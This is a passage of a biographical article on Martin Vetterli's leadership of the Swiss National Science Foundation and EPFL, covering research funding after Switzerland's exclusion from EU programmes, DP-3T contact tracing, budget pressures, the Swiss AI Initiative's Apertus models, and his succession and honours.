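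Vetterli considered gender equality probably the biggest challenge, alongside the promotion of young researchers, and favoured small but steady steps towards it. In July 2014 the foundation's Gender Equality Commission came up with the idea for PRIMA, a new grant for women likely to become professors. The commission's president, the biologist Susan Gasser, said Vetterli's personal interest in the subject had helped persuade her to take the post.

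The SNSF had required open access, meaning free online availability, since 2008. In July 2014 it extended the rule to books, which authors now had to make freely available after 24 months, and began to pay towards digital editions instead of printed ones. It supported 167 books that year with about CHF 1.9 million, according to its *Annual Report 2014*. In June 2014 it had also signed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, a call for evaluators to judge articles by their content rather than by the journal that published them. Vetterli had long argued for reproducible research and inherited the open access policy. SNSF (2016) credits him with campaigning for open access and open science on its behalf.

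### The vote of February 2014

On 9 February 2014, Swiss voters narrowly accepted the "Stop mass immigration" initiative. It conflicted with the country's agreement with the European Union on the free movement of people. The EU had tied Swiss participation in Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014–2020, to that agreement. On 26 February the European Commission announced that Switzerland could not take part as a full member that year, as reported in Science|Business' *Swiss government turns guarantor for its researchers* (2014).

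Researchers in Switzerland could therefore no longer apply to the European Research Council (ERC), which gives large grants for basic research. Between 2007 and 2013, 23% of Swiss proposals had succeeded, the highest rate of any country, and they had brought in more than twice as much money as they would have if it had been divided in proportion to national contributions.

Within weeks the SNSF set up a replacement, the Temporary Backup Schemes, with similar aims, sums and evaluation procedures. The first call ran from 15 to 25 March.

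| | Starting Grants | Consolidator Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Call opened | March 2014 | April 2014 |
| Maximum per project | CHF 1.5 million | CHF 2 million |
| Applications | 145 | 111 |
| Approved | 27 | 21 |
| Total awarded | CHF 40.6 million | CHF 39.6 million |

A 15% supplement for the host institutions brought the cost to about CHF 92 million. The government asked parliament in June to transfer CHF 94 million for the scheme, and parliament formally agreed on 1 December. Demand was slightly higher than for the equivalent ERC grants a year earlier, and the success rate was slightly lower, at 19%. The scheme replaced the money, but a national competition could not show how Swiss researchers compared with those in the rest of Europe, which was part of the value of an ERC grant.

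In September 2014, Switzerland and the EU agreed on a partial association that reopened the ERC to Swiss applicants until the end of 2016. The SNSF then dropped its plans for a third call. Vetterli was relieved but called the agreement a "stop-gap solution" and asked for a permanent one. The problem returned during his second term at EPFL, when the EU excluded Switzerland from full participation in the next programme, Horizon Europe.

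In a statement on the backup scheme, quoted in Horizon 2020 Projects' *Swiss Government announces new ‘ERC-type’ grants*, the SNSF said it was acting in line with the government's intention and in coordination with the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation. The foundation later named the scheme first among the projects to which Vetterli had made major contributions.

### The appointment of 2016

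The ETH Board, which supervises ETH Zurich, EPFL and four federal research institutes, runs the selection of EPFL's president and proposes a candidate to the Federal Council, the Swiss government, which makes the appointment. The board backed Vetterli unanimously, and on 24 February 2016 the Federal Council appointed him to a renewable four-year term starting on 1 January 2017 (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council appoints Martin Vetterli President of EPFL*, 2016). He did not seek a second term at the SNSF, where the epidemiologist Matthias Egger succeeded him.

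Patrick Aebischer had led EPFL for 16 years and left a much larger university. Saraga (2016), in *Never make unsubstantiated promises*, gives these figures:

| | 2000 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 4,899 | 10,124 |
| Doctoral students | 702 | 2,077 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 100 | 825 |
| Professors | 180 | 380 |

EPFL had become much more of a research university. The number of doctoral students had tripled and the number of postdoctoral researchers had grown eightfold, while the number of students per professor stayed at about 27. Aebischer, a medical researcher from outside the school, had added life sciences, merged 12 departments into five faculties, and introduced a doctoral school and the tenure track. He had also raised private money on a scale new to Switzerland, which drew criticism, especially over company-funded professorships.

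Saraga, who headed science communication at the SNSF, asked Aebischer whether it was a problem that his successor was 58 and had spent 21 years at EPFL. "No," Aebischer replied. "There's no reason to change everything every time." He said EPFL was in a period of consolidation, though he disliked the word, and that the younger generation should take over next time. Earlier in the interview, he had said that an institution needs new blood when serious reform becomes necessary. He therefore approved of an insider on the view that EPFL had already been reformed and now needed someone to make the reform last.

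### Management, open science and sustainability

Vetterli's presidency began more calmly than that of Aebischer, who in 2000 had refused to start work for two weeks until the ETH Board accepted the vice presidents he wanted. EPFL's management approved Vetterli's new structure after an internal consultation, and the board appointed the vice presidents he had proposed.

Under this structure, Pierre Vandergheynst became vice president for education and Andreas Mortensen vice president for research. Marc Gruber, a professor of entrepreneurship, took charge of innovation. Edouard Bugnion, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company VMware, became acting head of information systems, responsible for a digital strategy. Finances became a separate vice presidency. The vice president for human resources and operations took on sustainable development, along with buildings, safety and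 procurement (EPFL, 2016). This made sustainable development largely a part of campus operations. By 2022 Vetterli had set up a Vice Presidency for Responsible Transformation to make the campus more inclusive and sustainable.

In September 2018 he announced an Open Science Fund of CHF 3 million for 2019–2021, to support ideas from staff and students for making research more open and reproducible. The first call attracted nearly 50 applications, and nine projects received money. One promoted shared tests for software that designs digital circuits. Another, described in EPFL's *CDH project receives financing from Open Science Fund*, planned a secure computing platform where researchers could analyse recordings from the Montreux Jazz Festival without breaching copyright. EPFL's budget in 2016 was CHF 942 million, according to *Ecole polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne* (Larus, 2017), a presentation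 by the dean of computer and communication sciences. The fund's CHF 1 million a year was about 0.1% of that, enough to pay for examples but not to change practice in some 350 laboratories.

### Computational thinking for every student

Computational thinking means formulating a problem so that a computer can help solve it. EPFL distinguishes it from programming, because most of the effort comes before anyone writes code. Larus called computational thinking a major initiative of Vetterli's, although EPFL had taught the course at its centre, "Information, Computation, Communication", to all first-year students since 2013. That course was worth three credits, and programming was taught separately. The plan for autumn 2018 was to merge the two into a six-credit course that every student would have to pass, with the same standing as mathematical analysis and physics. EPFL had 1,752 first-year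 students in 2017.

The course had three parts:

- Computation: how to design an algorithm, how to estimate the time it needs, and which problems no algorithm can solve.
- Information and communication: how to turn a physical signal into zeros and ones and back again, how to compress data, and how to correct errors. Students also learn about entropy, which measures the information in a message and so limits how far a computer can compress it without loss.
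- Systems: how processors, memory, files and networks work, and how to protect them.

Two weeks of the second part covered sampling, filtering and reconstruction, the subject of much of Vetterli's own research.

Vandergheynst and Bugnion (2018) argued for the change in *The Role of Universities in the Digital Transformation of the Society*. Education at technical universities had rested on mathematics, which teaches rigorous reasoning, and physics, which teaches students to build models. Vandergheynst and Bugnion wanted to add a third foundation, reasoning about problems in terms of data, information and algorithms, because computation had joined experiment and theory as a way of doing science. Larus added that students enjoyed the material and came to see that computer science was more than programming.

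He also acknowledged difficulties. The timetable was already crowded, and teaching the whole university took a lot of work. About ten professors and lecturers shared the course, and many were uncomfortable outside their own field. At first the school had to "bribe" professors by letting them teach only one of the three parts. Students wanted to see applications, which was an argument for including programming, but each faculty preferred a different language. Larus also wondered whether specialist teaching staff would do better than professors.

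Finding out whether the course works is harder. EPFL's *Computational thinking assessment* describes existing tests as scarce, flawed for use in higher education and not validated for science and engineering students. Students' enjoyment of the course is therefore weak evidence that they solve problems better in their own subjects.

In a January 2019 interview summarised by the University of Lausanne (UNIL, 2019), Vetterli also called for continuing education and retraining for people already in work, to prepare Switzerland for digital change. He pointed to Singapore, which he said had introduced a social insurance to pay for retraining. By February 2018, EPFL's online courses had already attracted about 2.27 million registrations. Two-thirds came from people who were not students, and 90% of that group had a job.

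### Contact tracing and digital trust

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, EPFL and ETH Zurich took part in PEPP-PT, a project of 130 organisations in eight countries to build a contact-tracing app. In April 2020 the EPFL epidemiologist Marcel Salathé left the project, saying it was not open or transparent enough. Vetterli then confirmed on Swiss television that EPFL was looking for another solution, as reported in Swissinfo's *Swiss pull out of European contact tracing App project*. The two universities turned to Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (DP-3T), a protocol that their researchers were developing with colleagues from other European institutions.

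In a centralised contact-tracing system, a server creates the identifiers that phones exchange and works out who has met an infected person, so whoever controls the server can learn about people's contacts. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, moved both tasks to the phones. In their simplest design, each phone calculates a new secret key every day from the previous day's key. The calculation can't be reversed, so nobody can work out an earlier key from a later one. From each day's key, the phone generates a series of random-looking identifiers and broadcasts them by Bluetooth, switching to a new one at fixed intervals. Nearby phones store the identifiers they receive.

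A user who tests positive can upload the key from the first day they were probably contagious. Other phones download it, regenerate the identifiers and look for them in their own records. If the contact was close and long enough, the phone warns its owner. The server holds the keys of infected users but no record of whom they met, and both the server and the phones delete their data after 14 days.

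The design protects infected users less well than their contacts. Once an infected user's key is public, anyone with Bluetooth receivers around a district can link that user's past identifiers and follow their movements between receivers. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) concluded that DP-3T revealed too much about infected people, and cited an analysis by the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay, who argued that decentralisation creates new ways to attack privacy. Troncoso and colleagues acknowledged the weakness and offered two other designs that reduce it but require phones to download more data. Swiss data protection, cybersecurity and ethics authorities preferred the risk that a determined observer might track some infected people to the risk of trusting a central authority with everyone's contacts.

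In April 2020, Apple and Google published the specification for their own system, which they had based largely on an early version of DP-3T. More than 40 apps in Europe and the Americas came to use it. One was SwissCovid, which the Federal Office of Public Health commissioned and the company Ubique built. After a pilot that began on 25 May, SwissCovid became available to the public on 25 June. According to Swissinfo's *Top epidemiologist urges greater uptake of contact-tracing app*, it later had about 1.7 million active users, well short of the government's target of three million.

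EPFL's Center for Digital Trust helped build CrowdNotifier, a protocol for warning everyone who had been in the same room as an infected person, and tested it in EPFL classrooms. It also worked on an open-source version of SwissCovid, because Google kept its part of the code secret and the official app did not run on Android phones without Google's services.

Carmela Troncoso, an EPFL professor, led the research on DP-3T, which Vetterli did not design. The 2020 paper lists Bugnion and Larus among its contributors, but not Vetterli. His known role was institutional. He had put Bugnion in charge of information systems, and he publicly confirmed EPFL's break with the European project.

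### The renewal of 2020

In 2020 the Federal Council, again on the ETH Board's recommendation, gave Vetterli a second term. It stressed the importance of continuity and said EPFL's strategy had succeeded under an experienced decision-maker who knew Swiss research. It also praised the school's focus on basic research, its closer collaboration with ETH Zurich, and its stronger work in sustainability and energy, robotics, digitisation, imaging and artificial intelligence.

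The government added that EPFL had strengthened its position among the world's top universities. The rankings support this only loosely. EPFL was 18th in the 2020 QS ranking and 38th in that of Times Higher Education, according to Swissinfo's *Government shows confidence in EPFL president* (2020), whereas Larus had reported 12th and 30th place in 2017. Such changes may result as much from the rankings' methods as from the university's performance. EPFL was also seeking more federal funds to support its recent expansion, the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag* had reported in 2019. Vetterli said that he took the renewal as a sign of the government's trust, and his second term began on 1 January 2021.

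## Second term, artificial intelligence and succession, 2021–2026

Vetterli started his second term with five vice presidencies instead of six. He merged research and education under a provost, the chief academic officer at many universities abroad, and chose the mathematician Jan Hesthaven for the post. Another vice president, Matthias Gäumann, took over operations, human resources and information systems. The vice presidencies for finance and innovation continued as before. The one new post, the Vice Presidency for Responsible Transformation, went to Gisou van der Goot, a molecular biologist and dean of life sciences.

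### Responsible transformation

EPFL said Van der Goot's task was to strengthen values such as diversity and sustainability across the campus. Sustainable development had been part of campus operations, but now it and equality had their own representative on the management team. According to EPFL's *Equality and Diversity*, the Equal Opportunity Office became part of the new vice presidency.

EPFL's *Advancing Respect, Equality, Accessibility, Diversity & Inclusion* (2025) reports notable progress over the past decade in the share of women among the school's faculty and managers. That decade also covers Vetterli's first term and the end of Aebischer's presidency, so van der Goot's team can take credit for only part of the change. EPFL's *In terms of equality, many things are moving in the right direction* reports that the school had also recently made environmental sustainability part of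 its teaching.

Van der Goot left the management team when Vetterli did, and none of the six vice presidencies under Vetterli's successor is for responsible transformation. The equality office moved to a new Vice Presidency for Human Development, where it works more closely with personnel managers.

### Exclusion from Horizon Europe

In May 2021 the Federal Council broke off talks with the European Union on a treaty to govern their relations. The EU then refused to make Switzerland a full partner in Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021–2027. As in 2014, researchers in Switzerland could no longer apply to the European Research Council (ERC) or lead most joint European projects. In a 2019 interview summarised by the University of Lausanne, Vetterli had warned that isolation would harm Swiss research.

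In Bertrand Beauté's interview *Science is a competition* (2024), Vetterli called the financial impact of losing European funds limited because the SNSF had again set up replacement grants. European funds had made up about 6% of EPFL's budget, which would be roughly CHF 57 million a year based on the 2016 budget.

He was more concerned about who won the grants. He said the federal institutes had received half of the European money that came to Switzerland, but only a quarter when Switzerland gave out equivalent sums itself. He attributed this to politics mattering less, and expertise more, when the people deciding are further away. He added that European competitions were harder to win and more transparent.

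Vetterli knew both systems, since he had been at the SNSF during the first replacement scheme and Academia Europaea lists an ERC grant that he won in 2010 for research on sampling. But he was speaking for one of the institutions that had lost out, and the two percentages do not prove his explanation. National reviewers may have spread the money more widely for political reasons, or the federal institutes may be especially good at the kind of project the ERC prefers.

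Vetterli also argued that Switzerland, which used to lead many European projects, was becoming isolated. Students and professors still came to EPFL, but job candidates always asked about the country's relationship with Europe. Several Swiss start-ups had moved part of their business to the EU to keep access to European funds. In 2021 the government had announced that it would work more with countries such as China and the United States instead. Vetterli thought this was a poor substitute for working with Europe, because it is much easier to collaborate with neighbours than with partners on the other side of the world.

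The ETH Board similarly concluded in *Budget cuts and lack of compensation for inflation present challenges* (2023) that national funding could not make up for the disadvantages of exclusion.

In November 2023, Switzerland and the European Commission announced they would resume talks. Vetterli welcomed the news but spoke of a "sword of Damocles", since the talks could still fail over matters unrelated to research. He expected a popular vote to settle Switzerland's relationship with the EU, and he approved of that.

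Switzerland and the EU negotiated from March to December 2024. From 1 January 2025, the day after Vetterli left office, a transitional arrangement opened almost all of that year's Horizon Europe calls to researchers in Switzerland. In November 2025 the two sides signed an agreement on full association, which applied from the start of that year.

### More students and less money

Beauté interviewed Vetterli on 25 January 2024. That morning the Federal Council had announced cuts to reduce a deficit that could reach CHF 2.5 billion from 2025. ETH Zurich and EPFL would together receive CHF 100 million less than expected that year.

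Their budgets were already tight. The government had planned a 2% cut for 2024, and the ETH Domain, the group of institutions that the ETH Board supervises, receives no adjustment for inflation. With prices rising by 2–3%, the ETH Board estimated the total loss at up to 5% compared with the financial plan.

For 2025–2028 the Federal Council proposed CHF 29.7 billion for education, research and innovation. Vetterli praised the council for holding its first public consultation on such a proposal, but objected to the amounts. Funding for the ETH Domain would rise by 1.6%, while salaries had just risen by 2.5% to match inflation and EPFL's student numbers were growing by 4–5% a year. If funding grows by 1.6% a year and student numbers by 4.5%, funding per student falls by almost 3% a year before inflation.

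Vetterli said that student numbers had more than doubled, from 5,283 in 2010 to 10,894 in 2023. The English version of the interview calls these students undergraduates, but the figures probably include master's students and exclude doctoral students. A bachelor's degree takes three years, so 10,894 bachelor's students would mean an intake of more than 3,600 a year even if nobody dropped out, and EPFL was then discussing a limit of 3,000.

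EPFL opened a consultation on that limit in January 2024. The limit would apply for four years from autumn 2025 and restore the conditions of 2020. Anyone with a Swiss Matura, the school-leaving certificate that gives access to university, would keep the right to enrol, whatever their nationality. Only applicants with foreign certificates would have to compete for places.

Vetterli regretted the limit because it "shuts us out from many talents" and deprives Swiss industry of highly qualified graduates, but he saw no other way to protect the quality of EPFL's teaching.

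The ETH Board (2024) announced on 19 September that it had approved the limit at the request of EPFL's management. The limit will apply until autumn 2028 and may be extended. EPFL will select candidates by ability. Swiss citizens are exempt even if they went to school abroad.

The board described the 3,000 places as a quota for foreign students with foreign certificates, whereas Vetterli had spoken of 3,000 new undergraduates in all. Vetterli's version is more plausible, because EPFL had only 1,752 first-year students in total in 2017, and a quota of 3,000 for foreign certificates alone would exclude hardly anyone. Under a total limit, if 1,800 students with guaranteed access enrolled, 1,200 places would remain for everyone else.

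Such a limit can slow growth only where the growth comes from abroad. At ETH Zurich, bachelor's enrolments rose by 13% in 2024, and 80% of them came from Switzerland. The ETH Board also warned that the limit would not close the funding gap, even combined with a hiring freeze and a halt to investments in research on health, digitalisation, the environment and agriculture. It expected the ETH Domain's reserves to fall from CHF 1.5 billion at the end of 2019 to about CHF 300 million by the end of 2028.

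### The Swiss AI Initiative

Vetterli said there was no budget for new subjects such as artificial intelligence. But EPFL and ETH Zurich had access to a very large computer, and in December 2023 they launched the Swiss AI Initiative to build large language models, systems that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. The initiative was meant to publish how it trained these models and on what data, and to produce specialised models for fields such as medicine, robotics and climate science.

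More than 75 professors from about a dozen Swiss institutions had joined the initiative by its launch, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative aims for global leadership in AI*. They would use Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. The initiative planned to use ten million GPU hours in its first 12 months, according to EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024), which is equivalent to running the whole machine for about six weeks.

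At the launch, Hesthaven explained why openness was needed. Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, spoke of digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should not depend on a few foreign companies for essential technology.

The main result so far is Apertus, a language model whose name is Latin for "open". The two universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it on 2 September 2025 (EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, *Apertus*, 2025), eight months after Vetterli left office. It came in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

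The developers trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. About 40% of the data was not in English. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, they used only publicly available data, removed personal information and excluded websites whose owners had opted out. They published the training data and code as well as the finished model, whereas many companies release only the parameters of models they call open. The project used more than ten million GPU hours, and the ETH Board and the telecommunications company Swisscom helped fund it.

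Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026 (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026) and was still the latest version in November. It can process images and sound as well as text, and it is better at reasoning, following instructions and using other software. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive government documents, and journalists at the Basel news outlet Bajour use it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for changes in politicians' positions.

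Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads of Apertus, though downloads are a poor measure of actual use. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. The largest original model is well behind other downloadable models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Liip, a Zurich software agency, tested version 1.5 in a service that answers residents' questions. It gave more useful answers than the first version but too often included statements that the sources did not support. Liip had not yet used Apertus for clients.

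Marcel Salathé, the EPFL epidemiologist who left the European contact-tracing project in 2020, gave a similar assessment in his May 2026 slides, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Salathé, 2026). He called Apertus the best fully open academic model in the world, but said it could not compete with commercial models because of limited resources and legal constraints. Apertus is therefore most useful where people need to inspect a model or keep their data on their own computers. The next major version is due in 2027.

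Vetterli was president of EPFL when the initiative began, but it is not clear how far he shaped it. Few of his own remarks on AI can be traced. In the most pointed, from the interview with Beauté, he said that the government's 360-page funding proposal for 2025–2028 mentioned artificial intelligence only once. He called such an omission in 2023 "quite surprising". The count measures the government's attention to AI but not the funding AI would receive, because the ETH Domain can spend part of its general funding on it.

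Vetterli had earlier told the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* that COVID-19 had exposed how far Switzerland lagged behind in digitalisation, in politics as well as in everyday life. Swissinfo summarised the interview in *Pandemic is ‘wake-up call’ for Switzerland, says EPFL president*.

### The handover

In May 2023 the ETH Board began searching for a new EPFL president and called Vetterli's term his "second and last". It gave no reason for his departure. He turned 67 in October 2024, and a third term would have lasted until he was 71.

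On 27 March 2024 the Federal Council appointed Anna Fontcuberta i Morral, a 49-year-old materials scientist who works on semiconductors, to succeed Vetterli as president of EPFL. She joined EPFL in 2008 as a tenure-track assistant professor, became a full professor in 2019 and was associate vice president for centres and platforms when she was appointed. She is the first woman to lead either of the two federal institutes of technology.

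EPFL quotes Vetterli as saying that he was very happy with the choice of Anna Fontcuberta i Morral, whom he called an exceptional scientist who "grew up" at the school. Aebischer had said in 2016 that the younger generation should take over after Vetterli, and she was nine years younger at her appointment than Vetterli had been at his. Her career had also benefited from SNSF funding during his years there. The Federal Council's *Anna Fontcuberta i Morral named as new EPFL president* (2024) lists a 2015 grant from the foundation's backup scheme among her awards.

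Vetterli and his successor had nine months between her appointment and the handover to work together on the budget, the growing student body and investment in AI. Her management team combined old and new members. Gäumann stayed in charge of operations, and Edouard Bugnion, who had run information systems in Vetterli's first term, returned as vice president for innovation.

About 600 people attended a farewell event on 30 November 2024, where Vetterli looked back on his eight years as president. According to EPFL Alumni's *Celebration on Campus with Martin Vetterli and Anna Fontcuberta i Morral* (2024), he signed 17,852 diplomas in that time, almost 40% of the total held by EPFL's alumni. That figure reflects the school's growth since 2000, and the teaching that came with it, more than Vetterli's own work.

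Fontcuberta i Morral took office on 1 January 2025. Vetterli remained a full professor until 31 December 2025, according to EPFL's page *Vetterli, Martin*, which now lists him as professor emeritus. Two other full-professor entries on the page have no end date and are probably outdated.

Vetterli gave his honorary lecture, in French, on 10 November 2025. The abstract in EPFL Alumni's *Honorary Lecture of Martin Vetterli “When science optimism wins over technology pessimism”* (2025) starts with the history of science and moves on to data compression, especially the MP3 music format, which uses a filter bank. Vetterli wrote that MP3 had occupied him as both a researcher and a musician. He then planned to discuss how AI is changing scientific practice and what problems it raises for the theory of knowledge, and to end with the role of science in society.

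### Honours

Vetterli's first prize came from the engineering company Brown Boveri in 1986, for his doctoral thesis. His main honours since then are:

| Year | Honour | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Fellow of the IEEE | Contributions to electrical engineering |
| 1996 | National Latsis Prize | The best researcher under 40 in Switzerland, in any field |
| 2009 | Fellow of the ACM, an association of computer scientists | Contributions to computing |
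| 2010 | IEEE Signal Processing Society Award | Signal processing theory, technology and education |
| 2015 | US National Academy of Engineering, foreign member | Standing among engineers outside the United States |
| 2017 | IEEE Jack S. Kilby Signal Processing Medal | Work on sampling, signal representation and filter banks |
| 2021 | Honorary doctorates from KTH in Stockholm and the University of Bordeaux | Academic distinction |
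| 2025 | EURASIP Athanasios Papoulis Award | Influence on the teaching of signal processing |

The Kilby Medal is among the highest awards in his field. Academia Europaea lists it under 2017 and his EPFL profile under 2016, probably because the IEEE announces its medals the year before it presents them. The two sources also differ by a year on the 2010 award and on a technical achievement award of 2001 or 2002.

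Besides awards for single papers, Vetterli received a technical achievement award in 2008 from EURASIP, the European signal processing association. EURASIP's Papoulis Award is the most recent honour listed on his EPFL profile.
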